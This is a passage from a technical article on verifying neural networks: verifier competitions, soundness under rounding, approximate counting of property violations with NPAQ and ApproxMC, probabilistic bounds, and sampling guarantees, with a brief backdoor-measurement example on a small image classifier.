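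Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were due to a faulty property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The property seemed reasonable, but the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advice to turn, "clear of conflict" can score badly even if the intruder is far away. The team later decided that this behavior was acceptable. The last counterexample revealed a real error, an input on which a network's output contradicted the table it was supposed to approximate. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

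These are strong results for a system of this kind, since a proof covers every distance, angle and speed in the stated range. But none of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft stay apart, which also depends on how they move after the advice is given. Katz and colleagues left combining their proofs with an analysis of that movement to future work.

### Networks with up to 138 million parameters

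Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools for 2026. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks. The original experiments on them took from seconds to days per problem and left some unfinished, whereas the competition now gives each tool 116 seconds per problem.

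The largest network in the 2026 competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verification problems for this network range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. But parameter counts can make progress look greater than it is, because the people who submit problems often simplify the networks first. One set uses transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with only two or three layers, and they classify about 60 percent of images correctly. In another set, a much smaller network replaces the main part of an object detector.

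The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 problems in the regular track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It computes ranges as in the example above, but uses linear formulas to make them tighter, and it splits cases when the ranges are too wide. A graphics processor handles many cases at once.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organizers, ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on six image classifiers from the competition, with 10,000 test images for each classifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each image, the tool had to determine whether any small change could make the classifier give a wrong answer. It decided 95 percent of the 60,000 cases, but 14 percent timed out on the hardest classifier. The classifiers were trained for robustness that a verifier can certify, so the share of cases decided would probably be lower for an ordinary network of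 the same size.

That training also lowers accuracy. One of the six classifiers labels 83.5 percent of the original images correctly. The verifier proved that 66 percent stay correct when every color value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, and it ran out of time on another 6.6 percent. The classifier labels the remaining 11 percent or so correctly, but each of those images has a counterexample within that range.

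Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a correct one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. The winner did so once, fourth-placed NeuralSAT 94 times, and Agate, an unfinished tool, 955 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such failures, although its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote much of the code from plain-language instructions. A verifier with no detected errors may still be unsound, but some of the problems have known answers, which makes errors easier to catch. One set encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable Boolean formulas as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does.

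### Proofs and rounded numbers

Even a verifier without programming errors may prove something about a network slightly different from the one in use. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Reluplex does not guarantee soundness, because it computes with rounded numbers. Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding but is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex instead measures the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recomputes its equations if the error exceeds one in a million, which makes a wrong proof unlikely but still possible.

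The competition has faced the same problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample if it violated the property within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question. One tool could prove the exact property while another returned a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 the organizers therefore required the input to meet its conditions exactly and ran it through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but the organizers do not use the result to penalize a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference program also rounds, so under this rule borderline verdicts are reproducible but still depend on the software.

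Szász and colleagues' objection in *No Soundness in the Real World* goes beyond borderline cases. They distinguish soundness in theory, where a verifier correctly bounds the output of a network that computes with exact numbers, from soundness in practice, where it correctly bounds the output of the deployed program. They built networks to exploit this gap. They also argue that achieving soundness in practice is computationally much harder.

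A safety margin may be enough to handle accidental rounding errors. For example, if the limit is 70, the proof can show that the score stays below 69. But a margin gives little protection against someone who designs a network to amplify rounding differences. A buyer who gets both the network and its proof from an untrusted supplier would therefore need a proof about the arithmetic of the deployed program.

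### The wording of the call

Reluplex answers only yes or no, and so do the tools in the competition. The proposal to go beyond such answers predates most of this work. Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper in July 2016 for a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University on safety and control for AI, and they have revised it several times since. Their running example is a car that must keep a safe distance from everything around it. From October 2017 on, the paper pairs the following challenges and principles, given here roughly as in the later revisions:

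| Challenge | Source of the difficulty | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling the environment | Nobody can list every variable that matters in city traffic, and human behavior varies | Learn models from data, use probabilities where estimates are reliable, and find assumptions that the car can monitor while driving |
| Specification | "Pedestrian" has no formal definition | Specify the whole system first, for example by a minimum distance, and derive requirements for its parts |
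| Modeling systems that learn | Networks have millions of parameters and may change with new data | Replace the network with a simpler abstraction, and have it supply explanations |
| Computational engines | Most tools answer only yes or no, and training data must follow a suitable distribution | Develop randomized and quantitative formal methods |
| Correct-by-construction design | No established method leads from a specification to a learned component | Synthesize components from examples and specifications, and monitor them in operation |

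The phrase "randomized and quantitative formal methods" combines two earlier proposals by Seshia and colleagues. In 2016, their fourth challenge was to generate training data, and they proposed "randomized formal methods" for it, meaning algorithms that produce random test inputs under formal constraints. Their fifth challenge was to make verification scale, and their proposals for it included quantitative verification. The October 2017 version of their paper merged the two ideas into one principle, which calls for randomized and quantitative formal methods for data generation, testing and verification. This left room for correct-by-construction design as the fifth challenge.

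A later revision calls for "compositional, randomized, and quantitative formal methods". Compositional methods verify parts separately and combine the results. By 2022 the five principles had become fifteen, three for each challenge, and controlled randomization and quantitative analysis were listed separately.

"Randomized" describes how a method works, and "quantitative" describes the kind of answer it gives. An algorithm can make random choices and still answer yes or no, while an exact count of violations is quantitative but uses no randomness. Estimation with an (ε, δ) guarantee combines the two, but it is only one of several methods that fit the phrase "randomized and quantitative."

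### Are the premises right?

Researchers call for randomized and quantitative methods partly because many requirements are numerical. Developers of learned systems usually state their goals as costs or rewards, and Seshia and colleagues add that the behavior of people around a car may need a probabilistic model.

A skeptic can reply that a threshold turns any number into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chance of a collision is below one in a billion per hour. A yes-or-no tool can even find some numbers by repetition. Katz and colleagues asked whether an ACAS Xu network gives the same advice when every input changes by at most δ:

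if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every input i, then the network gives the same advice for x′ and x

At one tested point, the solver found a counterexample for δ = 0.05 and a proof for δ = 0.025, so the largest safe value lies between them. Repeatedly testing the midpoint would narrow the range further.

This works because a larger δ can only make the property harder to satisfy, so the answer changes just once as δ grows. To compare the chance of a collision with the threshold, the tool would first have to compute or bound that chance. Quantitative methods are therefore still needed even if the user only wants a yes or a no. A user who gets a "no" will usually also want to know whether the chance is twice the limit or a thousand times it.

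A second argument for quantitative methods is that a trained system nearly always has some counterexample, so a "no" adds little information. Seshia and colleagues make only the weaker claim that small disturbances can cause various learning algorithms to fail. The evidence for the stronger claim is mixed. The image classifier described above loses some of its correct answers under small changes, and the useful information is that 66 percent of all test images remain correctly classified. Yes-or-no proofs for individual images, counted over the test set, already supply this percentage. The ACAS Xu networks, in contrast, satisfied most of the properties that Katz and colleagues specified. The stronger claim seems to hold for systems with very many inputs and broad properties, but not for small networks with narrow properties.

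The more serious problem with relying on a low failure rate is that an adversary needs only one counterexample. Someone who wants a classifier to misread a stop sign can use an attack program that repeatedly changes an image in whatever direction most increases the classifier's error. Such programs can find failures that random testing would almost always miss. To make the transformer problems in the 2026 competition hard enough, their designers ran such an attack from 1,000 starting points and removed the images for which it found a counterexample.

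Yes-or-no verification is appropriate when an opponent chooses the inputs, as with weapons and most security software. In those cases, a small failure rate is no substitute for a proof. This applies much less to a sepsis alarm, because patients do not choose their vital signs to mislead it. The number of patients the alarm misses matters more than whether it could ever miss one.

The third premise is that worst-case models of environments such as city traffic cause too many false alarms. Seshia and colleagues want to use probabilities where developers can estimate them reliably and worst-case models elsewhere.

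But data are scarcest for rare events, which are often the dangerous ones. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, but they may accept a reassuring collision probability without question even if it was computed from a wrong model. Engineers can also remove some false alarms without probabilities, by ruling out impossible behavior in the environment model. Seshia and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They insist that probabilities learned from data are only estimates, and suggest models in which each probability has a range instead of a single value. A verifier can then compute the worst case over these ranges. The result is still a number and depends less on any single estimate, but wide ranges may make it too pessimistic to be useful.

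Finally, full verification is often undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Seshia and colleagues give the example of hybrid systems, which switch between modes (such as cruising and braking) while quantities such as speed change continuously. Even when their behavior is linear, no algorithm can always decide whether they can reach a given state.

Asking for a number does not solve this problem, because an exact count of violations would also show whether there were any. Exact counting is therefore at least as hard as deciding. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that even the verification of yes-or-no specifications was likely to be undecidable. In the later revision, they say this of specifications "Boolean or quantitative". Undecidability is therefore a reason to approximate or to study narrower problems. It also does not affect every learned system.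 With exact arithmetic, Reluplex can in principle decide any question of the kind described above about a single run of a ReLU network. The difficulty arises when a network controls a vehicle over time.

For such cases, Seshia and colleagues recommend using a numerical score to search simulations for failures. Suppose the car must stay at least 5 meters from other vehicles. If it comes no closer than 7 meters in a simulated drive, its score, or margin, is 2. An optimization program varies the traffic to shrink the margin, and a drive with a margin below 0 is a counterexample. The score only guides the search, so if the search finds no counterexample, the probability of a collision is still unknown.

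### Engines or building blocks

In the 2016 version, Seshia and colleagues say that AI-based systems will need "analogs" of SAT and SMT solvers, meaning general engines that generate data, test systems and verify them. They hoped to generate training data by control improvisation, a technique for producing random examples under several kinds of constraint, and in 2017 they noted that it relies on constrained sampling and model counting. They treated samplers as tools and did not ask anyone to verify them.

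That step comes from Meel, Pote and Chakraborty's interpretation in *On Testing of Samplers*. Meel had already worked with Seshia on these techniques, co-writing all three papers on sampling and counting that Seshia and colleagues cite. The step is a sensible extension, because if a method's guarantee assumes that its random inputs follow a certain distribution, a faulty sampler can invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign. But checking a sampler is a far smaller task than checking a car or a sepsis alarm, so success with samplers is weak evidence that checking those systems is feasible.

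The developers of network verifiers have mostly kept to yes-or-no questions. The plans Ladner and colleagues list for later competitions include stricter soundness tests and, in the long run, requiring tools to supply proofs with their verdicts. None of these plans would reward a tool for computing the number of inputs that violate a property or the probability of a violation. Bensalem and colleagues come closer to the call for randomized and quantitative methods by recommending statistical guarantees, though their main reason is that they consider proofs about whole learned systems infeasible.

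## Counting the inputs that violate a property

The verifiers in the annual competition look for one input that violates a property. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool that estimates how many such inputs there are for small neural networks. Meel, one of the five authors, tested samplers a year later.

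Baluta and colleagues write φ for a formula that describes a network together with a property, and R(φ) for the set of assignments that satisfy φ. Neural quantitative verification means computing |R(φ)|, the size of this set. If the property describes a failure, |R(φ)| is the number of counterexamples. The toy triage program has four possible inputs, one for each combination of low oxygen and a racing pulse, and two of them are counterexamples.

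The approximate version of the problem asks for a number r that satisfies

|R(φ)| / (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε) · |R(φ)|

with probability at least 1 − δ. By default, NPAQ uses ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If 1,000 inputs violate the property, r then lies between 556 and 1,800 with a probability of at least 80 percent.

This ε limits the error to a factor, whereas the ε in the hospital test limited it to a number of percentage points. An estimate that may be off by one percentage point is useless for a rare failure, such as one that affects one input in a million, because the same estimate would also be consistent with no failures at all. An estimate within a factor of 1.8 still gives the right order of magnitude.

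### Why counting is hard

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems. Each asks how many solutions exist, in a setting where a computer can quickly check any single proposed solution. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in #P. The standard example is model counting for Boolean formulas.

Baluta and colleagues proved that neural quantitative verification is #P-hard. They translate any Boolean formula into a network and a property, much as in the NP-completeness proof for ReLU networks. The translation also preserves the count, since each satisfying assignment of the formula corresponds to exactly one solution of the network problem. Counting those solutions is therefore at least as hard as model counting.

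Computer scientists widely believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) note in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* that counting remains intractable even for some very simple kinds of formula, including those without negation, such as "(L or P) and (P or U)". Finding a solution to such a formula is easy, because setting every variable to true always works.

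Approximating the count is easier than computing it exactly, but it is still hard. If no input violates the property, the inequality above forces r to be 0, and if at least one does, r must be greater than 0. So anyone who can approximate the count can also answer the yes-or-no question of whether any input violates the property, which is NP-complete. Conversely, a moderate number of yes-or-no questions is enough to approximate the count.

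### Counting with random parity constraints

NPAQ passes its formulas to ApproxMC, a program that uses a SAT solver to estimate the number of solutions. ApproxMC randomly thins out the solutions until few enough remain to list, counts those, and scales the result back up (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*).

It does the thinning with parity constraints. A parity constraint selects some of the variables and requires either that an odd number of them be true or that an even number be true. To draw one at random, the program flips a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it, and another to choose between odd and even. In the toy triage program, the constraint "an odd number of L and U are true" keeps the counterexample with low oxygen alone and removes the one with a racing pulse alone.

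Take a formula with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 solutions, a number that the program does not know. With ε = 0.8, ApproxMC proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the SAT solver for solutions one at a time and excludes each one it has seen. If the solver runs out before reaching 73, the program returns the exact count and stops. Here the solver reaches 73.
2. It adds random parity constraints to the formula. Each one removes about half of the remaining solutions, so 14 constraints leave about 1,048,576 / 2¹⁴ = 64.
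3. It looks for the smallest number of constraints that leaves fewer than 73 solutions. Suppose this number is 14, and the solver finds 61 solutions and then proves that there are no others.
4. It multiplies 61 by 2¹⁴, which gives an estimate of 999,424. This is about 5 percent too low.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random constraints and returns the median of the estimates.

Fixing variables, for example by requiring that L be true, is a less reliable way to thin out the solutions, because solutions often resemble each other. If L is true in all of them, the requirement removes none, and the program wrongly doubles its estimate. Random parity constraints avoid this problem. Any two solutions differ in at least one variable, and the coin flip for that variable decides whether they end up on the same side of the constraint. Whether one solution survives therefore gives no information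 about whether another does.

This independence between pairs limits how far the number of survivors is likely to be from its average. When the average is 64, the variance is at most 64, so the standard deviation is at most 8. With exactly 14 constraints, Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the estimate has less than an 8 percent chance of missing the true count by more than a factor of 1.8. But the program sets the number of constraints after checking how many solutions remain, and the proof that allows for this only guarantees that the chance of error is at most 36 percent per round.

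Taking the median makes up for this. With δ = 0.2, the program runs nine rounds, and the median can be wrong only if at least five rounds are wrong. If each round fails independently with probability 0.36, the probability of five or more failures is 0.19, just under the permitted 0.2. Seven rounds would not be enough, since the probability of four or more failures would be 0.22.

A smaller ε requires more computation. The threshold of 73 comes from a formula that contains (1 + 1/ε)², and it rises to about 1,300 solutions per round for ε = 0.1. The number of variables matters less, because the number of solver calls grows only with its logarithm. Each call can still take very long, however, because the problem it solves is NP-complete.

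### Turning a network into a formula

ApproxMC needs a Boolean formula, so Baluta and colleagues work with binarized networks. In the internal layers of such a network, every weight and every unit's output is either +1 or −1. Developers use these networks on small devices because they need little memory and run fast.

Each internal unit adds up its weighted inputs, shifts and rescales the sum with fitted numbers, and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0. Baluta and colleagues give the example of a unit with three inputs, each with weight +1, that outputs +1 when

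(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) · 0.8 + 2 ≥ 0

This simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. Since each input is +1 or −1, the sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the condition holds exactly when at least two of the three inputs are +1. Every internal unit turns into a rule like this, with no fractions.

Such rules still have to become formulas made of "and", "or" and "not". A list of every way in which at least 50 of 100 inputs can be true would be far too long. Encoders instead describe a small circuit that sorts the inputs, true ones first, and require that position 50 be true. The formula's size then stays roughly proportional to the network's, but the formula has extra variables for the circuit's wires.

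Extra variables do not affect whether a solution exists, but they can make the count of solutions wrong. Consider the rule "at least two of x₁ and x₃", which has one solution, in which both are true. The sorting circuit has two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and the formula requires y₂ to be true. This forces x₁ and x₃ to be true but leaves y₁ free, so the formula has two satisfying assignments instead of one. With 100 such free variables, the count would be too high by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

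Baluta and colleagues therefore require the encoding to be "equi-witnessable", which means it meets two conditions. Every solution of the original problem must extend to at least one solution of the new formula, and every solution of the new formula must be a solution of the original problem when the extra variables are ignored. The right count is then the number of different settings of the original variables that appear in solutions of the new formula. ApproxMC can compute this directly, because it treats two solutions as the same if they agree on the original variables and draws its parity constraints only over those variables. Baluta and colleagues also prove that joining formulas with "and" preserves both conditions, so NPAQ can encode a network unit by unit.

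### 84 networks and 1,056 formulas

The experiments used 84 binarized networks with one to three internal layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some recognize handwritten digits in black-and-white, 10-by-10-pixel images, and others predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The team wrote 1,056 formulas about the networks' robustness, hidden backdoors and fairness, which a later section covers.

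NPAQ had 24 hours, one processor core and 4 gigabytes of memory for each formula. It solved 1,025 of them, or 97.1 percent, most within 12 hours. Translating a network took at most a minute, so nearly all the time went into counting. Of the 31 formulas it failed to solve, 27 concerned the largest networks, which had three internal layers. Even these networks are tiny compared with the 138-million-parameter image classifier in the 2026 competition, for which yes-or-no tools can decide at least some properties.

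The team also varied ε on three formulas. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.1 made the runs about 16 times longer, but the estimates differed by at most about 10 percent. The actual errors therefore seem to be much smaller than the guaranteed factor of 1.8, though three formulas are a small sample.

### Images a few pixels away

To measure robustness, Baluta and colleagues took 30 test images and counted, for each one, the nearby images to which the network gives a different label. A 10-by-10 image has 100 pixels. The number of images that one can reach by flipping at most two of them, including the original, is

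1 + 100 + (100 · 99) / 2 = 5,051

For a network with one internal layer of 100 units, the label changed on an average of 561 of these 5,051 images, or 11.1 percent. The table compares this network, which labels 76 percent of ordinary test images correctly, with one that has three internal layers and labels 88 percent correctly.

| Pixels flipped | Images | Label changes, one layer | Label changes, three layers | Unfinished counts, three layers |
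|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 5,051 | 561 (11.1%) | 664 (13.2%) | 0 of 30 |
| Exactly 3 | 161,700 | 26,631 (16.5%) | 25,917 (16.0%) | 1 of 30 |
| Exactly 4 | 3,921,225 | 685,415 (17.5%) | 830,129 (21.2%) | 4 of 30 |
| Exactly 5 | 75,287,520 | 16,765,457 (22.3%) | 29,138,314 (38.7%) | 17 of 30 |

If both networks have at least one counterexample near a given image, a yes-or-no verifier can't show which is more robust there, but counting the counterexamples can. The table suggests that the more accurate network is less robust when five pixels change, although NPAQ finished only 13 of the 30 counts for that entry.

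Baluta and colleagues compare ordinary networks with networks trained for robustness on deliberately altered images. In 11 of 16 cases, the network trained on altered images had more misclassified neighbors than the ordinary one. They conclude that the NPAQ results confirm an earlier claim that ordinary binarized networks are more robust.

The guarantee is too weak to support this conclusion. An estimate of 561 is compatible with any true count from 312 to 1,010. Two networks with the same true count could get estimates that differ by a factor of up to 3.24, and the largest difference in the 11 cases is a factor of 1.9. The actual errors in the estimates were probably much smaller than the guarantee allows, but the evidence for that comes from three other formulas.

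A simpler way to get the numbers is to run each network on every image and count the changed labels exactly. A computer can do this for one network and 5,051 images in a moment. For the 75 million images in the last row, the largest network needs about 50,000 additions per image, or about 4 trillion in total, which a modern processor can do in minutes. NPAQ failed to finish 17 of these counts even with 24 hours for each. The robustness study illustrates the question well, but it does not show that approximate counting is necessary to answer it.

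The other two applications do need it, because the fairness formulas range over 2⁶⁶ possible inputs and the backdoor formulas over 2⁹⁶. At a billion inputs per second, trying all 2⁶⁶ would take more than 2,000 years. NPAQ solved 94.8 percent of these formulas within 24 hours. Random testing would also be feasible in spaces this large if failures were common, but finding very rare failures would take far too many tests.

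### Inputs that never occur

In the backdoor study, an attacker trains a network to give any image containing a certain pattern a label of the attacker's choice. The pattern fixes 4 of the 100 pixels, and NPAQ counts how many of the 2⁹⁶ settings of the remaining pixels lead to that label. The count therefore ranges over images that almost all look like random static.

For one network, the attacker's target label was 9. Between the 10th and 30th passes through the training data, the attack's success rate rose from 62 to 78 percent on test images with the pattern but fell from 12.1 to 0.2 percent across all 2⁹⁶ images. Anyone who judged the danger by the count would conclude that the attack had almost stopped working, even though it had become more effective on digits.

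The count is correct, but it gives every possible input the same weight. The share of inputs that violate the property equals the failure rate in use only if all inputs are equally likely. In a triage model, a patient aged 104 with a pulse of 240 would count as much as a patient aged 60 with a pulse of 90.

Weighted counting can correct this. As Zhang, Ge and Ma describe it, each variable gets a weight between 0 and 1, and its negation gets the rest. The weight of an assignment is the product of these numbers, and the counter adds up the weights of all solutions. Suppose 10 percent of patients have low oxygen and 20 percent have a racing pulse. The two failures of the toy triage program then contribute

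0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.26

so the program fails on 26 percent of patients instead of the 50 percent that plain counting gives. This calculation assumes that low oxygen and a racing pulse occur independently, which is false for real patients. Researchers can describe such dependencies with additional variables, but they first have to know them. Baluta and colleagues left weighted counting to future work.

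### Who checks the counter?

Running the network can confirm a counterexample but not an estimate such as 999,424. The estimate may be wrong because of bad luck or a bug, and δ accounts only for bad luck. Tan and colleagues, again including Meel, addressed bugs by combining a proof about the algorithm with a check of each run.

They wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The proof shows that the algorithm satisfies the (ε, δ) guarantee, and nobody has to repeat it for a new formula. It does not cover the program that people run, which contains many optimizations and relies on a complicated SAT solver.

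For that reason, a modified version of ApproxMC also writes a certificate for each run. If a round ends with 14 parity constraints, the certificate lists at least 73 solutions that satisfy the first 13, and all the solutions that satisfy all 14. A separate checker generates the same constraints from the same random bits and tests every listed solution. It also uses another verified program to check a proof that no other solutions satisfy all 14. Adding a constraint can only remove solutions, so these checks show that 14 was the right place to stop, and ApproxMC's many other solver calls need no proof.

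Tan and colleagues give a small example, a formula with 180 solutions for which the certified answer is 184. The checker would also have accepted 150 or 250 if the random constraints had produced either answer. It certifies only that the program followed the proven procedure, not that the answer is close to the truth. But however faulty the counter is, the probability that the checker accepts an answer outside the permitted range is at most δ.

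The guarantee depends on the random bits, which Tan and colleagues assume come from a trusted source. If the seller of an AI system could try many sets of bits and submit only the most favorable certificate, the guarantee would no longer hold, so the bits should come from the buyer or a third party.

Writing certificates adds little overhead. On a collection of 1,896 counting problems, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, the ordinary program solved 1,211 and the modified one solved 1,202. Checking the certificates adds more overhead. The checker confirmed 1,018 of the 1,202 certificates, ran out of memory on 138 and ran out of time on 46. For the certificates it confirmed, checking took on average 4.6 times as long as counting.

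The work revealed several errors that developers and users had missed. The SAT solver had a bug in its handling of parity constraints, which the developers' usual random tests could not detect. The program's random bits were slightly biased, and certain random seeds could make it loop forever. One step of the published proof also requires ε to be at most 1, a condition the proof had omitted. The developers have fixed the programs. Baluta and colleagues used a version of ApproxMC that predates these fixes, but nothing suggests that the errors affected their counts.

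Certification also reduces performance, because the certificates do not yet cover two newer techniques with which ApproxMC solves 1,787 of the 1,896 problems. Nor do they cover the translation of the network into a formula, where a careless encoding can double the count. The correctness of that step still depends on Baluta and colleagues' written proofs and code. The test problems came from areas such as circuits, planning and logistics, so it is unclear how well the checker would handle formulas from neural networks, which can have millions of variables.

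### Ordinary networks

Most networks are not binarized, and binarizing an ordinary network generally changes which inputs violate the property. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore count violations in ordinary networks directly. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimals to make their number finite, and report the violation rate, the share of these inputs that violate the property. They prove that counting the violations is #P-complete.

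The exact method uses a yes-or-no verifier to check whether a given range of inputs contains any that violate the property and whether it contains any that satisfy it. If it contains both, the method cuts the range in half and checks each half. It stops when every piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then counts the inputs in the unsafe pieces. In one example, two inputs each range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 · 101 = 10,201 points, of which 8,951, or 87.7 percent, violate the property.

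The running time of exact counting rises steeply with the number of inputs. It took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, and did not finish in 24 hours for networks with five inputs and the same hidden layers.

Marzari and colleagues also developed a randomized method, CountingProVe. It cuts the range at a point estimated to leave half of the violations on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, it multiplies the number of violations in that piece by 2ˢ and lowers the result slightly.

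Uneven cuts do not bias the result. Each violating input survives s coin flips with probability 1/2ˢ, so the scaled count is correct on average before the reduction. Markov's inequality then implies that the result of a single run exceeds the true rate with a probability below 98.6 percent. This guarantee is very weak, so CountingProVe takes the lowest result of 350 runs. The probability that all 350 are too high is below 1 percent, which makes the lowest result a lower bound with 99 percent confidence. Applying the same method to the safe inputs gives an upper bound.

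CountingProVe took about two hours for the networks with five inputs and 64 hidden units, and about four hours for each of the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden units. For one ACAS Xu network, it found that between 2.35 and 5.22 percent of the inputs in the range violate the property. The intervals for the five ACAS Xu networks in the main results all overlap, so they do not show which network is safest.

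The property is also questionable. It is the same faulty property that accounted for 35 of the 36 counterexamples in the Reluplex experiments, yet Marzari and colleagues call the inputs that violate it unsafe. A violation rate of a few percent sounds more alarming than a single counterexample, but it is evidence of unsafe behavior only if the property correctly defines what is safe.

### Bounds without a margin for bad luck

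Other methods compute guaranteed bounds without randomness. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for regions of the input space in which the network provably gives a desired output. If these regions do not overlap, their volumes add up to a lower bound on the share of inputs for which the property holds.

The small network from the Reluplex example, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), shows how this works. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and we want the share of inputs for which y is at most 0.5. PREMAP encloses each ReLU between straight lines. Over this range, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. This bound shows only that y is at most 1, so PREMAP can't prove the property for any input. It then splits the range at 0. On the right half, y equals x, which proves the property for x from 0 to 0.5. By symmetry, the left half proves it for x from −0.5 to 0. The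 proven regions cover half of the range, which is the exact answer in this case.

Users of PREMAP set a minimum share of inputs and ask for a proof that at least this share satisfies the property. One test used a network with four inputs and 21 hidden units that gives climb and descent advice to an aircraft. In the test scenario, another aircraft is below and descending, so the right advice is "clear of conflict". PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to prove that the network gives this advice for at least 90 percent of the inputs. A similar proof took about seven minutes for a network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units that lands a simulated spacecraft.

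A 90 percent share is far below what aviation requires. The remaining 10 percent may or may not be safe, because the tool stops when it reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues also report that for larger networks with several output conditions, the work increases sharply as the target approaches 100 percent.

PREMAP can handle some networks with many more inputs by splitting on whether a hidden unit is active instead of on the inputs. On a digit classifier with 784 pixels and six layers of 100 units, it let every pixel of a test image change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about six minutes, it found regions that cover about 75 percent of the correctly classified images in that range. When 16 pixels in the center could take any value, it covered only 43 percent before reaching its limit. The regions are proven to contain only correctly classified images, but these percentages come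 from random samples. Exact volumes are infeasible to compute here, since one of the methods that Zhang, Ge and Ma survey works well up to about 10 dimensions and runs out of memory soon after.

PREMAP measures volume, so it treats all inputs in the range as equally likely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) lets the user choose the probability distribution of the inputs. Its algorithm divides the input space into boxes and computes a range of possible outputs for each box. If all outputs in the range violate the property, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the probability of a violation. If all of them satisfy the property, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound, which starts at 100 percent. It divides the undecided boxes further.

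Suppose a triage model is proved to violate the property throughout boxes with a total probability of 1.2 percent and to satisfy it throughout boxes with a total of 97.5 percent, leaving 1.3 percent undecided. The chance of a violation is then between 1.2 and 2.5 percent. If the hospital's limit is 3 percent, the algorithm can stop, because it has proved that the model stays below the limit. If the limit is 2 percent, it has to continue. The result has no error probability δ, which Boetius and colleagues consider an advantage in high-risk applications such as medicine and flight.

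The approach benefits from progress in yes-or-no verification because it computes the ranges for the boxes with the same techniques that the competition's leading tools use. In a study of the ACAS Xu networks' robustness to random disturbances, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, while an earlier tool with equally certain bounds took 33 minutes. It was also faster than a successor to CountingProVe that gives only a confidence interval.

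The bounds are only as good as the distribution the user supplies, which must be simple enough for the algorithm to compute the probability of each box. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although the algorithm rarely has to divide every input. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, while doing the same to the 784 pixels of a digit image would give 2⁷⁸⁴.

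## Estimating failure probabilities by sampling

Exact counting and splitting the input space into boxes both become slow as a network gains inputs. Sampling avoids this problem because the tester runs the system on random inputs and counts the failures, without examining its inner workings.

### Where the sample size comes from

The (ε, δ) guarantee for the triage model rested on Hoeffding's inequality. Its derivation is short and shows where the assumptions enter. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise, let p be the true failure rate, and let p̂ be the share of failures in n runs. Markov's inequality says that a nonnegative quantity reaches a value a with probability at most its average divided by a. Applied to exp(t · Σ(Xᵢ − p)), for any t > 0, it gives

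chance that p̂ − p ≥ ε ≤ exp(−tnε) · average of exp(t · Σ(Xᵢ − p))

If the runs are independent, the average on the right is a product of n separate averages, and each of these is at most exp(t²/8). The bound becomes exp(−tnε + nt²/8), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Underestimates have the same bound, so the total chance of error is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). This is at most δ if

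n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This formula gave the figure of 18,445 patients for the triage model. It requires independent runs. Scoring 1,845 patients ten times each does not count as 18,450 runs, because a model that scores a patient wrongly once will probably score that patient wrongly again.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of the same width for every possible p, so the interval is wider than necessary when failures are uncommon. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses the exact probability of each number of failures. For the triage model's 369 failures, it gives a range of about 1.8 to 2.2 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent from Hoeffding's inequality. A loose bound can also make a model decline to answer more often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares three methods that let a language model answer only when its risk is provably low.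 On the 51 configurations that all three certified, the model declined 7.6 percent of cases with Hoeffding's bound and 6.2 percent with the tightest bound.

### Three divided by n

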